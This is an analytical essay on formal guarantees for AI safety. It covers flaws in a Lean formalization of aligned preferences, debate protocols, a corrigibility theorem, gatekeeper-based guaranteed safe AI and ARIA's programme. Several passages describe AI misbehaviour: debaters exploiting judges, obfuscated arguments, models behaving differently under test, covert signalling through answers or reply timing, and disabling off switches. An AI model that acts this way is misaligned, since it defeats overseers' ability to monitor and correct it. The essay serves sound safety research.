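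### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Alignment researchers often model an AI system as an agent that maximizes expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which this model is right. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of finitely many outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, it ranks p at least as high as r.
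- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, it prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four has a utility function. This gives every outcome a number, and the agent ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. We can find these numbers by setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. If a holiday in Paris is the best outcome and one in a remote village is the worst, and the agent is indifferent between a holiday in Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, then Rome has a utility of 0.7.

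Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalized the theorem in Isabelle. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized it in Lean and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment and other fields. Li acknowledges some of the idealizations, calling completeness "an idealization of actual behavior" and noting that people violate independence in a well-known experiment, the Allais paradox.

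The theorem covers only exact representation by a utility function. If an agent prefers p to q, q to r and r to p for even one trio of lotteries, no utility function represents its preferences. The theorem does not establish whether one approximates them.

The continuity axiom in Li's listing has a more basic problem. This and the other deductions below concern the code printed in the paper of 18 May 2025, not the linked repository. The printed axiom requires a strict preference only between p and r, so q may tie with either of them, or even be one of them. If p and q are both Paris for certain and r is the village for certain, the axiom requires a gamble with some chance of the village that the agent strictly prefers to Paris for certain. Independence implies the opposite, as Li proves in one of the paper's first claims.

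The printed axioms therefore contradict each other if the agent strictly prefers any lottery to another, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them. The theorem that a utility function exists is still true, but it is nearly vacuous because it covers only this agent.

Continuity is easy to repair, and the classical theorem is not in doubt. The axiom should require that the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, as it does in a worked example elsewhere in the paper. Independence needs no repair. Li splits it into one rule for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the single rule Parsert uses in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, the Isabelle source file.

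Parsert and Kaliszyk describe the axioms as necessary as well as sufficient, which means that every agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies them. Li reports having checked that such agents satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity for an agent that prefers Paris to the village would have failed and revealed the fault.

### Li's definition of an aligned AI

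Separate code in the paper's section on AI defines what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences. The definition is a structure that combines the AI's preferences and utility function with a relation for human preferences and two conditions, a safety constraint and a deference principle. Repairing the continuity axiom would not fix the problems with these conditions.

In ordinary notation, p ≽ q means that the AI ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q. The safety constraint requires that if p gives a catastrophic outcome any chance, there is some lottery q with q ≽ p. Li writes that this "ensures the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophic outcomes", but every agent meets the constraint, including one that wants a catastrophe more than anything else. The lottery q can be p itself, because an AI with complete preferences ranks every lottery at least as high as that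 same lottery.

One could require a q that the AI strictly prefers to p. For an agent with a utility function, this means that no catastrophic outcome is among its best outcomes. That would exclude the agent that most wants a catastrophe, but the condition is still weak. An AI with a utility of 1 for curing a disease, 0.9 for a catastrophe and 0 for no change would satisfy it, and would choose the catastrophe over no change whenever it could not cure the disease.

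A much stronger condition is that the AI prefers every lottery without a risk of catastrophe to every lottery with one. This conflicts even with the repaired continuity axiom if the AI prefers one safe outcome to another. Suppose it prefers the cure to no change, and no change to a catastrophe. Continuity then requires it to prefer some gamble between the cure and a catastrophe over no change. Setting the utility of a catastrophe at minus a million only lowers the acceptable risk to just under one in a million. An AI that accepts no such risk must violate one of the theorem's axioms.

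Under the deference principle, the AI must have p ≽ q if H(p, r) implies H(q, r) for every lottery r, where H is the human preference relation. Whether this is deference depends on how one reads H. The table assumes that human preferences are transitive and rank every lottery at least as high as itself.

| Meaning of H(a, b) | When the condition on p and q holds | Effect of requiring p ≽ q |
|---|---|---|
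| People like a at least as much as b | People like q at least as much as p | The AI reverses people's ranking |
| People like b at least as much as a | People like p at least as much as q | The AI follows people's ranking |

In the appendix, Li explains in words that if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, the AI should prefer p to q. This principle is sensible and uses the first reading of H, but p and q are swapped in the code. Under that reading, the code therefore requires the AI to rank a cure no higher than a plague if people prefer the cure.

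Correcting the direction would not be enough, because H is a field of the structure. Whoever builds an "aligned" AI in Lean also supplies the human preferences, and can choose ones that fit the AI. With the code as printed, defining H(a, b) as b ≽ a makes the deference principle true for any AI. Every agent that maximizes expected utility then counts as aligned, whatever its utility function. To rule this out, the author would have to fix H before anyone chooses the AI. The claim that H describes real people would still be a modeling assumption.

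The code for learning from human feedback includes an axiom that if a dataset of comparisons is not empty and contains no direct contradiction, and a reward model fits it, then the model's preferences are complete and transitive. A reward model has a utility function and a preference relation. By default the relation ranks lotteries by expected utility, but in Lean anyone who builds a model can override the default.

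This makes the axiom contradictory. For example, a dataset might contain only the comparison "p over q", where p and q are different lotteries. A model whose relation holds for that pair and no other fits this dataset. By the axiom, the relation is then complete and must hold between p and p, but it does not. If the default stays in place, the axiom is true but unnecessary, because expected utilities are real numbers, which are already ordered completely and transitively. Neither result depends on the data.

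The code for safe exploration has a similar gap. It requires a policy to assign zero probability to any action whose safety value is below a threshold, but the builder also fills in the fields for the safety values and the threshold. Setting all of them to zero makes every policy safe. The surrounding text mentions a theorem, `verified_regret_bound`, that does not appear in the listings.

Comments in the code mark several parts as simplified or as placeholders. The classical theorem does not depend on these parts, and the kernel did not verify Li's alignment claims about them.

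### A theorem about debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a more substantial theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It concerns tasks too long for people to check in full. Two AI systems debate the answer, and people judge only a small part of the argument. Google DeepMind published a Lean formalization, in which the debaters are named Alice and Bob and the verifier is named Vera.

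The debate follows a list of instructions, M, that leads through T steps to a yes or a no. Some steps call for human judgement. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know from published studies whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. At such a step the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, for example 75%.
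2. Bob accepts this number or challenges it.
3. If Bob accepts, a random draw with that probability settles the answer, and the debate moves to the next step.
4. If Bob challenges, the debate ends and Vera puts this one question to many human raters. Alice wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

If Bob never makes a challenge, the answer at the last step stands.

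The theorem represents human judgement by an oracle O, which answers each question z with yes with a fixed probability O(z). The main hypothesis is that M is K-Lipschitz at O. This means that for every other oracle O′,

|P(M gives yes with O) − P(M gives yes with O′)| ≤ K · δ,

where δ is the largest difference between O(z) and O′(z) for any question z. So K works as an error term for human judgement: if the judgements shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of a yes at the end shifts by at most K points. The paper requires this for every input to M. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lean version uses a slightly weaker condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

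K depends on how an argument combines its judgements. Suppose M sends the oracle 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If the oracle always returns yes, K is 1,000, and lowering each probability to 99.9% reduces the chance of a final yes to 37%. If M instead sends 1,001 questions, each with a 90% chance of a yes, and outputs the majority answer, small shifts in those probabilities have almost no effect, and K is below 2.5.

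The theorem also assumes that M outputs yes with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no. Under these assumptions, if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets a yes with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps that probability to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest one needs a number of operations proportional to K²·T·log T. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority raises the 3/5 to 99%.

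The number of human judgements is at most proportional to K² and does not grow with T, but it is large. In the paper's protocol, Vera collects 192·d²·ln 100 judgements after a challenge, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million. Asking people every question in the argument would take fewer judgements unless the argument contained more than about 20 million questions. For the argument with 1,000 questions and K = 1,000, the formula gives about 20 trillion judgements.

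These constants make the proof simple, and a more careful proof could reduce them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version over those in the paper. The growth with K² is harder to avoid, because distinguishing two probabilities that differ by 1/K takes roughly K² samples.

### What the debate theorem would require in practice

| Assumption | What it would require of real models and people |
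|---|---|
| M is K-Lipschitz with a small K | The argument has enough redundancy that a small shift in human judgement cannot change its result |
| Each answer is an independent draw with a fixed probability | Raters do not tire, confer or change their standards |
| The debaters can consult O | The models can predict human judgements. For K = 1, the proof needs an honest Alice's estimates to be within about 0.08 percentage points |
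| M gives the right answer more than 2/3 of the time with O | People could check the whole argument step by step, given enough time, and their judgements would lead to the truth |
| One debater follows the honest strategy | Training produces a debater that does this |

The need for accurate predictions is probably the clearest idealization. No pollster can predict to within 0.08 points how many people will see a flaw in a study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may make the debaters too powerful, and ask whether a less accurate oracle would be enough. The proof already allows some error, since Alice can estimate each probability from samples, but the allowed error shrinks as K grows.

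Mistakes that people share are a different problem, because the theorem treats O as the standard of correct judgement. If a cleverly worded passage convinces 90% of raters that a flawed study is sound, then 90% is the correct probability under the theorem, and Bob loses if he challenges that figure. Millions more judgements would only confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that human judgement is "fallible in many ways" and leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

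The theorem shows that the honest strategy exists and wins more often than not. This is a reason to train models by having them debate each other, but it does not establish that they will learn the honest strategy. *debate with self play best of n optimization* tested a substitute for such training that takes less compute, in which a debater produces several candidates and the experimenters select the best one. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker AI models. Selecting from ten candidates improved accuracy by 20–40%, but in some cases it also found arguments that exploited the judge. Deeper debates were more robust to this. Human judges may have different weaknesses, but the results are a reason to doubt that a judge stays reliable when a debater optimizes against it.

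The formalization does not remove any of these assumptions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They write that its main purpose was to learn Lean 4. Irving (2023) announced it on the Lean forum in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts questions to the oracle, but not other computing time or memory. Being open about these limits makes the result easier to use, because readers can see which parts still need evidence.

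### Prover-estimator debate

The 2023 theorem covers only arguments that people could check in full if they had enough time. Without this limit, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which is long and has a flaw somewhere in it. Producing such an argument takes little computation, but finding the flaw takes more than the honest opponent has.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the protocol to deal with this. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If an argument has 100 steps and about one is probably wrong, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being correct and the whole argument about 37%. A dishonest prover who does not know where the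 flaw is cannot easily show that any of these estimates is wrong. Under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The most important of these assumptions is stability, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the main claim's probability much. The 100-step argument is unstable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the main claim's probability from 37% to 90%. Honest provers therefore need stable arguments, just as the earlier theorem requires a small K.

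A majority vote can provide stability, as in the example with 1,001 questions. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the 2025 paper uses such a vote and assumes that each subclaim has several independent pieces of supporting evidence. The post quotes Brown-Cohen and colleagues as saying that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". Its author, who does not work on debate, says that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed the problem as open.

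When 101 independent pieces of evidence each point to the right answer with a probability of 60%, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 come from the same source and are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The list of judgements may look the same in both cases, so anyone who bases a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on this protocol would need evidence about where the judgements came from.

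### A corrigibility theorem with learning error

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with five separate utility functions, which cover deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Weights put them in a strict order of priority, so success at the task cannot make up for a failure to defer.

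Nayebi first proves that such an agent is corrigible in a game with a single round. A later theorem covers games with many rounds. It bounds the probability that the agent violates a safety property, even if the agent has learned each utility function with a mean-squared error of ε and its plans fall short of the best ones by ε. This is more useful for a real system than a theorem about perfectly learned values, which no training method is likely to produce.

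As a simplified example, suppose the agent chooses a harmful action only if its learned utilities are wrong by at least 0.1. If the mean-squared error is ε, the probability of such a large error is at most ε/0.1². For ε = 0.0001, this limit is 1% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the limits add up to 1,000%, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100%. To keep the total below 1%, the learning must be accurate enough that ε is below 0.0000001.

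The limit still depends on a modeling assumption, because a mean-squared error is an average over some set of situations. A utility function that is right in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and wrong by 1 in the other has a mean-squared error of 0.0001. If the agent meets these situations at random, the error will rarely matter. But if the error makes a harmful situation look very good, an agent that searches for high utility may seek it out. Measurements on a random sample would then greatly underestimate the risk, so testers need to measure the error in the situations the agent seeks out.

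Nayebi also proves that if attackers can modify the agent, no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. This is because attackers could make an agent run some other program and disable the off switch if that program ever halts, and no general method can decide whether a program halts. A program can decide whether an agent stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps.

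## World models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The theorems about debate and corrigibility concern idealized AI systems. Some researchers also want to prove theorems about how a particular AI system will affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines several such proposals in one framework. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

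The guaranteed safe AI framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model and, if it does, produces a certificate, such as a proof.

Without a world model, people can prove only that a system gives certain outputs for certain inputs, for example that braking software sends the brake command whenever the sensor reads 12 m or less. Proving that this command stops the car requires a world model. In Zave and Jackson's formula, D, S ⊢ R, the world model corresponds to D and the safety specification to R.

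One way to use the framework is as a gatekeeper between an AI system and the world:

1. People write the world model and the specification, probably with help from AI, and decide how much risk to accept.
2. The AI system proposes an action, a plan or a program, together with a proof that it meets the specification in the world model.
3. The gatekeeper, a simple program, checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the proposal takes effect. If not, the gatekeeper blocks it, and a simpler backup system takes over where one is needed.

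The proof is about the AI system's proposals, so nobody has to understand the system itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), but replies that the approach does not try to verify large models.

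### The guarantee as a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues represent the AI system by a policy π, a rule that chooses each action based on past observations and actions. For every state of the world and every action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It gives a set because the model can leave open which distribution is right.

Let H(π, m) be the set of all probability distributions over complete histories that can result when π acts in m. If the specification limits the probability of a violation, the certificate establishes that

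P(violation) ≤ δ for every P in H(π, m),

where δ is the risk that people have decided to accept. A conclusion about the deployed system needs one more premise,

P* is in H(π, m),

where P* is the distribution that describes what really happens when people deploy π. The two lines together imply that P*(violation) ≤ δ.

A proof assistant can check a proof of the first line and the step to the conclusion. The second line is a modeling assumption, and according to Smith and Fetzer's argument, only observation can support it. The framework's definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier cannot check that it does.

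The accepted risk δ need not be zero. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, wrote in 2024 that its advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme based on these ideas, replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-author Ben Goldhaber gave the example of an AI system that plans for a power grid, with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its specified limits.

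### Options for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. They list six levels for the world model.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
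| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the safest because it assumes nothing about the world, but few useful claims about physical effects could meet it. The stopping-distance theorem could not meet it, because the road has no friction in some possible worlds.

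The paper describes difficulties at the other levels. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, but this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or ecosystems. Language models could write world models as readable programs, but getting these programs to predict accurately would be a main challenge. Models learned from data are prone to confident errors in new situations. Deriving models from physics would take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues also think it "dubious" that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate.

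The options for the specification run from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 1 relies on human judges and level 2 on an AI system that interprets written rules. Level 3 covers a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. Levels 4 to 6 are specifications that use neural networks to recognize human concepts, specifications that AI assembles from parts people have audited, and comprehensive specifications written by hand.

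The verifier has eleven levels. The lowest are kinds of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody knows how much it has covered when it stops. Level 8, the minimum for strong guarantees, adds a limit on how much remains uncovered after a given time. Level 9 guarantees a limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

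A high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof can be about a level 1 simulator, which nobody can read.

### Models that allow for many possible behaviors

Ammann's main answer to doubts about accuracy is that a world model can be right without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not its actual value. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen, and usually more.

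Suppose an AI system drives a vehicle around a closed depot at up to 10 m/s. Every 0.1 s, it requests permission from the gatekeeper to keep driving. In the world model, the brakes engage within 0.1 s of a command and then slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² or more. The model does not assign probabilities to the possible decelerations, so the gatekeeper has to use the lowest one, 5 m/s².

If the gatekeeper grants the request, the vehicle travels up to 1 m before the next check. It could then need another metre before the brakes take hold and 10 m to stop. The gatekeeper therefore grants the request only if the nearest obstacle is more than 12 m away. Otherwise, the backup system brakes.

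Before each step, the gatekeeper confirms only that the backup could still stop the vehicle afterwards, so it does not have to predict the vehicle's route. Repeating this check extends the guarantee for as long as the vehicle runs. Ammann describes a similar design, the black-box simplex architecture, in reply to Dickson's objection that guarantees would hold only for short periods.

If the world model allows for more possibilities, the vehicle needs more room.

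| What the world model allows | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles and a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² | 12 m |
| The same floor, with people who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s | 16.4 m |
| The same floor, with people who may run in any direction at up to 8 m/s | 29.6 m |
| Stationary obstacles and a wet floor, with a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² | 18.7 m |
| Stationary obstacles and an icy floor, with a deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s² | 102 m |

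The rows with people use the 2.2 seconds the vehicle may need to stop, during which someone walking towards it covers up to 4.4 m. The model assumes only a top speed for people and allows them to walk anywhere, so it involves no psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method for human behavior because the model stays readable however complicated people are.

A model that allows for more possibilities is safer to assume but less useful. If it allowed for a frictionless floor, the vehicle could never be permitted to move. In a comment on Ammann's post, someone who is evidently Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being empty. This goes too far for the depot, which may well be able to keep 16.4 m of floor clear. The objection is stronger where no model is both true and narrow enough to permit anything useful.

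### A probability distribution over world models

Instead of choosing one world model, an AI system could learn a probability for each of many. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to Bengio for the fullest account of this approach, which Bengio calls a cautious scientist AI. Let T be a theory of how the world works and D the data so far. The probability that an action a causes harm is then

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T),

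where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory's prediction counts in proportion to how probable the data make that theory. This protects against overconfidence, because an AI system that has little relevant data will still give weight to theories that disagree.

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to generate theories at rates that roughly match their probabilities. With more training, the network should get closer to the true probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues would also bias the network toward theories that people can read.

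The approach assumes that at least one of the theories considered is good enough. Suppose every theory considered for the depot assumes a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². No amount of data will then lead the AI system to predict the lower deceleration caused by ice, because a theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

It also needs data that distinguish between the theories. Suppose the vehicle slows at 5 m/s² in all weather under one theory, but at only 3 m/s² in the wet under another. Both theories make the same predictions for dry days, so a million dry drives leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the second theory started with a probability of one in 1,000, it still has that probability on the first rainy day. The AI system would then put the risk of driving to 12 m from a wall before braking at one in 1,000, although the vehicle would almost certainly hit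 the wall.

The network must also find improbable theories that predict a disaster. If such a theory has a probability of one in 10,000 and the AI system draws 1,000 theories at random, it misses that theory about 90% of the time. Ammann acknowledges that when a guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computation, nobody can fully trust the estimate when a decision is due.

### The argument for the approach

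The case for guaranteed safe AI has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will be dangerous enough that society should demand a numerical limit on their risk, as it does for aircraft and nuclear power plants.
2. Testing alone cannot establish a good enough limit.
3. A proof relative to a world model can establish one, if the model is accurate or errs on the side of caution.
4. People can build such models, and write matching specifications, for the uses that matter.
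5. AI will make the modeling and proving cheap enough, soon enough.

Critics mostly don't dispute the demand for a numerical limit. To support it, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better. Engineers achieved this with theory, measurement and safety margins, mostly without machine-checked proofs, so the comparison is better evidence for good models than for formal verification.

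The argument against relying on tests is that they cover only some situations. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently. Validating a world model takes tests too, but a physical object such as a concrete floor does not change its behavior when it is measured. People do change their behavior, however, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. That would undermine a world model of traffic as much as it would a record of a million safe miles.

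### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes and answers, objects that any guarantee will apply only to a greatly simplified representation of the world, and that a prover would need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. Google researchers needed years to map a tiny fragment of a human brain, so complete data about a person are a long way off.

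Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. The depot's gatekeeper needs only a distance reading that is never too high and a speed reading that is never too low, not the position of every pallet. This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, at least for systems whose safety depends on a few measurable quantities. The approach still relies on a modeling assumption, which is now that reality always stays within the model's limits. Hatfield-Dodds makes this complaint about the framework as a whole: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

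Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can take the model's possible errors into account. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, this limit is 97% for an eight-hour day but only about 0.003% for a year of such days. The chance of an accident may be lower than this limit implies, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but a limit of 0.003% is too low to be useful. The value of ε also has to come from measurements and, like the learning error in Nayebi's theorem, may be higher for the plans that an AI system seeks out.

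Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI system's own model may be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can read. A proof of safety also needs a more complete model than an attack does. To prove that nobody can break into a building, the proof has to cover every way in, while an attacker needs to know only one. A dangerous AI system could therefore exist long before anyone has a world model good enough to prove it safe.

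Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but some methods need weaker assumptions than others. For example, a fence around the depot prevents most accidents to passers-by even if nobody knows how well the vehicle brakes.

### Physics and easily verified designs

Dickson also doubts that anyone can extend guarantees from software to physical systems. The Perseverance rover's landing on Mars relied on formally verified software, but the verification covered only the program. It did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

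Some advocates answer that physicists already have theories with no known errors under everyday conditions. A proof could start from those theories, with a specification that also keeps the system within the conditions where they hold. But properties such as a particular tyre's grip are hard to derive from physical laws, so engineers usually measure them. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation that the engineers had fitted to data. They represented the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the model's error.

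Omohundro gives a better answer in a comment on Ammann's post, arguing that engineers can design systems that simplify the world, as chip makers do with rules that ensure their circuits behave predictably, so they do not have to model its full complexity. For the depot, this could mean a motor that physically cannot drive the vehicle faster than 2 m/s. The vehicle would then need only 0.8 m of clear floor on a dry surface and 4.4 m on ice, so nobody would need an accurate model of the floor. However, the vehicle would take five times as long to cross the depot.

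### How soon AI could do the work

Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems but expects little help with the harder work of modeling and specification. Dickson argues that if these tasks require a superintelligent AI system, help will arrive too late. Ammann replies that AI can already suggest parts of a model and generate counterexamples, as programming assistants do for code. People would remain responsible for auditing the result, since a model written by AI alone could contain the AI's mistakes or serve its own aims.

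Progress since then has been uneven across these tasks. When Ammann wrote, the best success rate on miniF2F, an olympiad mathematics benchmark, had just risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI had proved the Navier–Stokes theorem and quickly checked the proof in Lean. The expectation that proofs would become easy to produce has held up well, but there is no comparable result for models of the physical or social world.

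### Three proposals for a DNA synthesizer

The main example in this dispute is the DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order and could help someone produce a dangerous virus. Much of the disagreement arises because critics and advocates are discussing different specifications.

| What the proof would establish | What the world model would have to describe |
|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine's electronics, its chemistry and possible tampering |
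| No protein of a given virus lets it enter a human cell | How every protein of the virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells |
| The risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a limit | How molecular structure relates to disease |

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes this proposal. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level.

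Omohundro answers that the proposal was only for an approved list, which a biosafety board could draw up, so the machine would need no knowledge of biology. But the harder version that the critics address also appears in the framework paper, which Omohundro co-wrote. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit.

An approved list needs a much simpler world model because people make the biological judgement in advance. If the board made a mistake, the machine could produce something dangerous even though the theorem would still be true. The board would also have to consider what someone could assemble from several permitted pieces. Researchers who wanted a new sequence would have to wait for approval, so the list would most restrict the newest work.

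Even the simple version needs a link between the proof and a physical machine. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device. These measures would make substitution harder, but they depend on a model of what an attacker can do to the hardware.

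Ammann proposes checking whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell. This would require modeling pairs of proteins within a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius, instead of a whole body. The check would be cautious, so it would reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the check is too hard for current technology. It is a much smaller task than the one Dickson describes, but it covers less, since a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, can do great harm without infecting a human cell.

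### An assistant that answers medical questions

The depot works well because its quantities have physical limits and braking is nearly always safe. An AI system that gives medical advice has neither advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues list among their examples a medical diagnosis agent whose world model covers the human body and its surroundings.

Suppose the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that an answer leads to serious harm, and someone asks for the correct dose of a painkiller. If the world model allows people to do anything, it includes a user who reads the answer and then takes the whole packet. It also includes a user who is refused an answer, guesses the dose and gets it wrong. The gatekeeper would have to block both answering and refusing, which is impossible.

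The world model must exclude some human behavior or limit how often it occurs, or it would permit nothing. In the depot, the model can assume a top running speed, and the engineers can choose one that nobody exceeds. There is no comparable limit on how people interpret advice, and surveys of how often they misread it could soon be out of date.

There is little dispute about chatbots. Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI promising for them, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well and where small causes do not have large, unpredictable effects. Ammann's examples include power grids and supply chains.

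A powerful AI system could also influence people through details of its answers that look harmless. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a calculation with a single solution, but medical advice has many acceptable wordings. A commenter adds that the system could send a message through how long it takes to reply.

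Given these limits, it is unclear how much danger the approach would remove. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, and that securing software and critical infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI system could do. Ammann's reply is a good reason to fund the work, but it supports a much more modest claim than guaranteed safety, because a gatekeeper has no effect on an AI system that someone runs without one.

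### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann now directs it. According to the current programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees and, by doing so, to help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

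ARIA has since changed the methods and aims of its Safeguarded AI programme. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialized AI. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for modeling and verification.

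ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, citing rapid AI progress on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

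Because of the change, a large practical test of the most disputed premise will come later, if at all. The change does not prove Dickson right, since none of the reasons for it is that world models of physical systems turned out to be impossible. The first-round projects continue, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

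As of early December 2026, the programme has two parts, tools and applications, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. According to ARIA's funding page, more teams can apply at any time.

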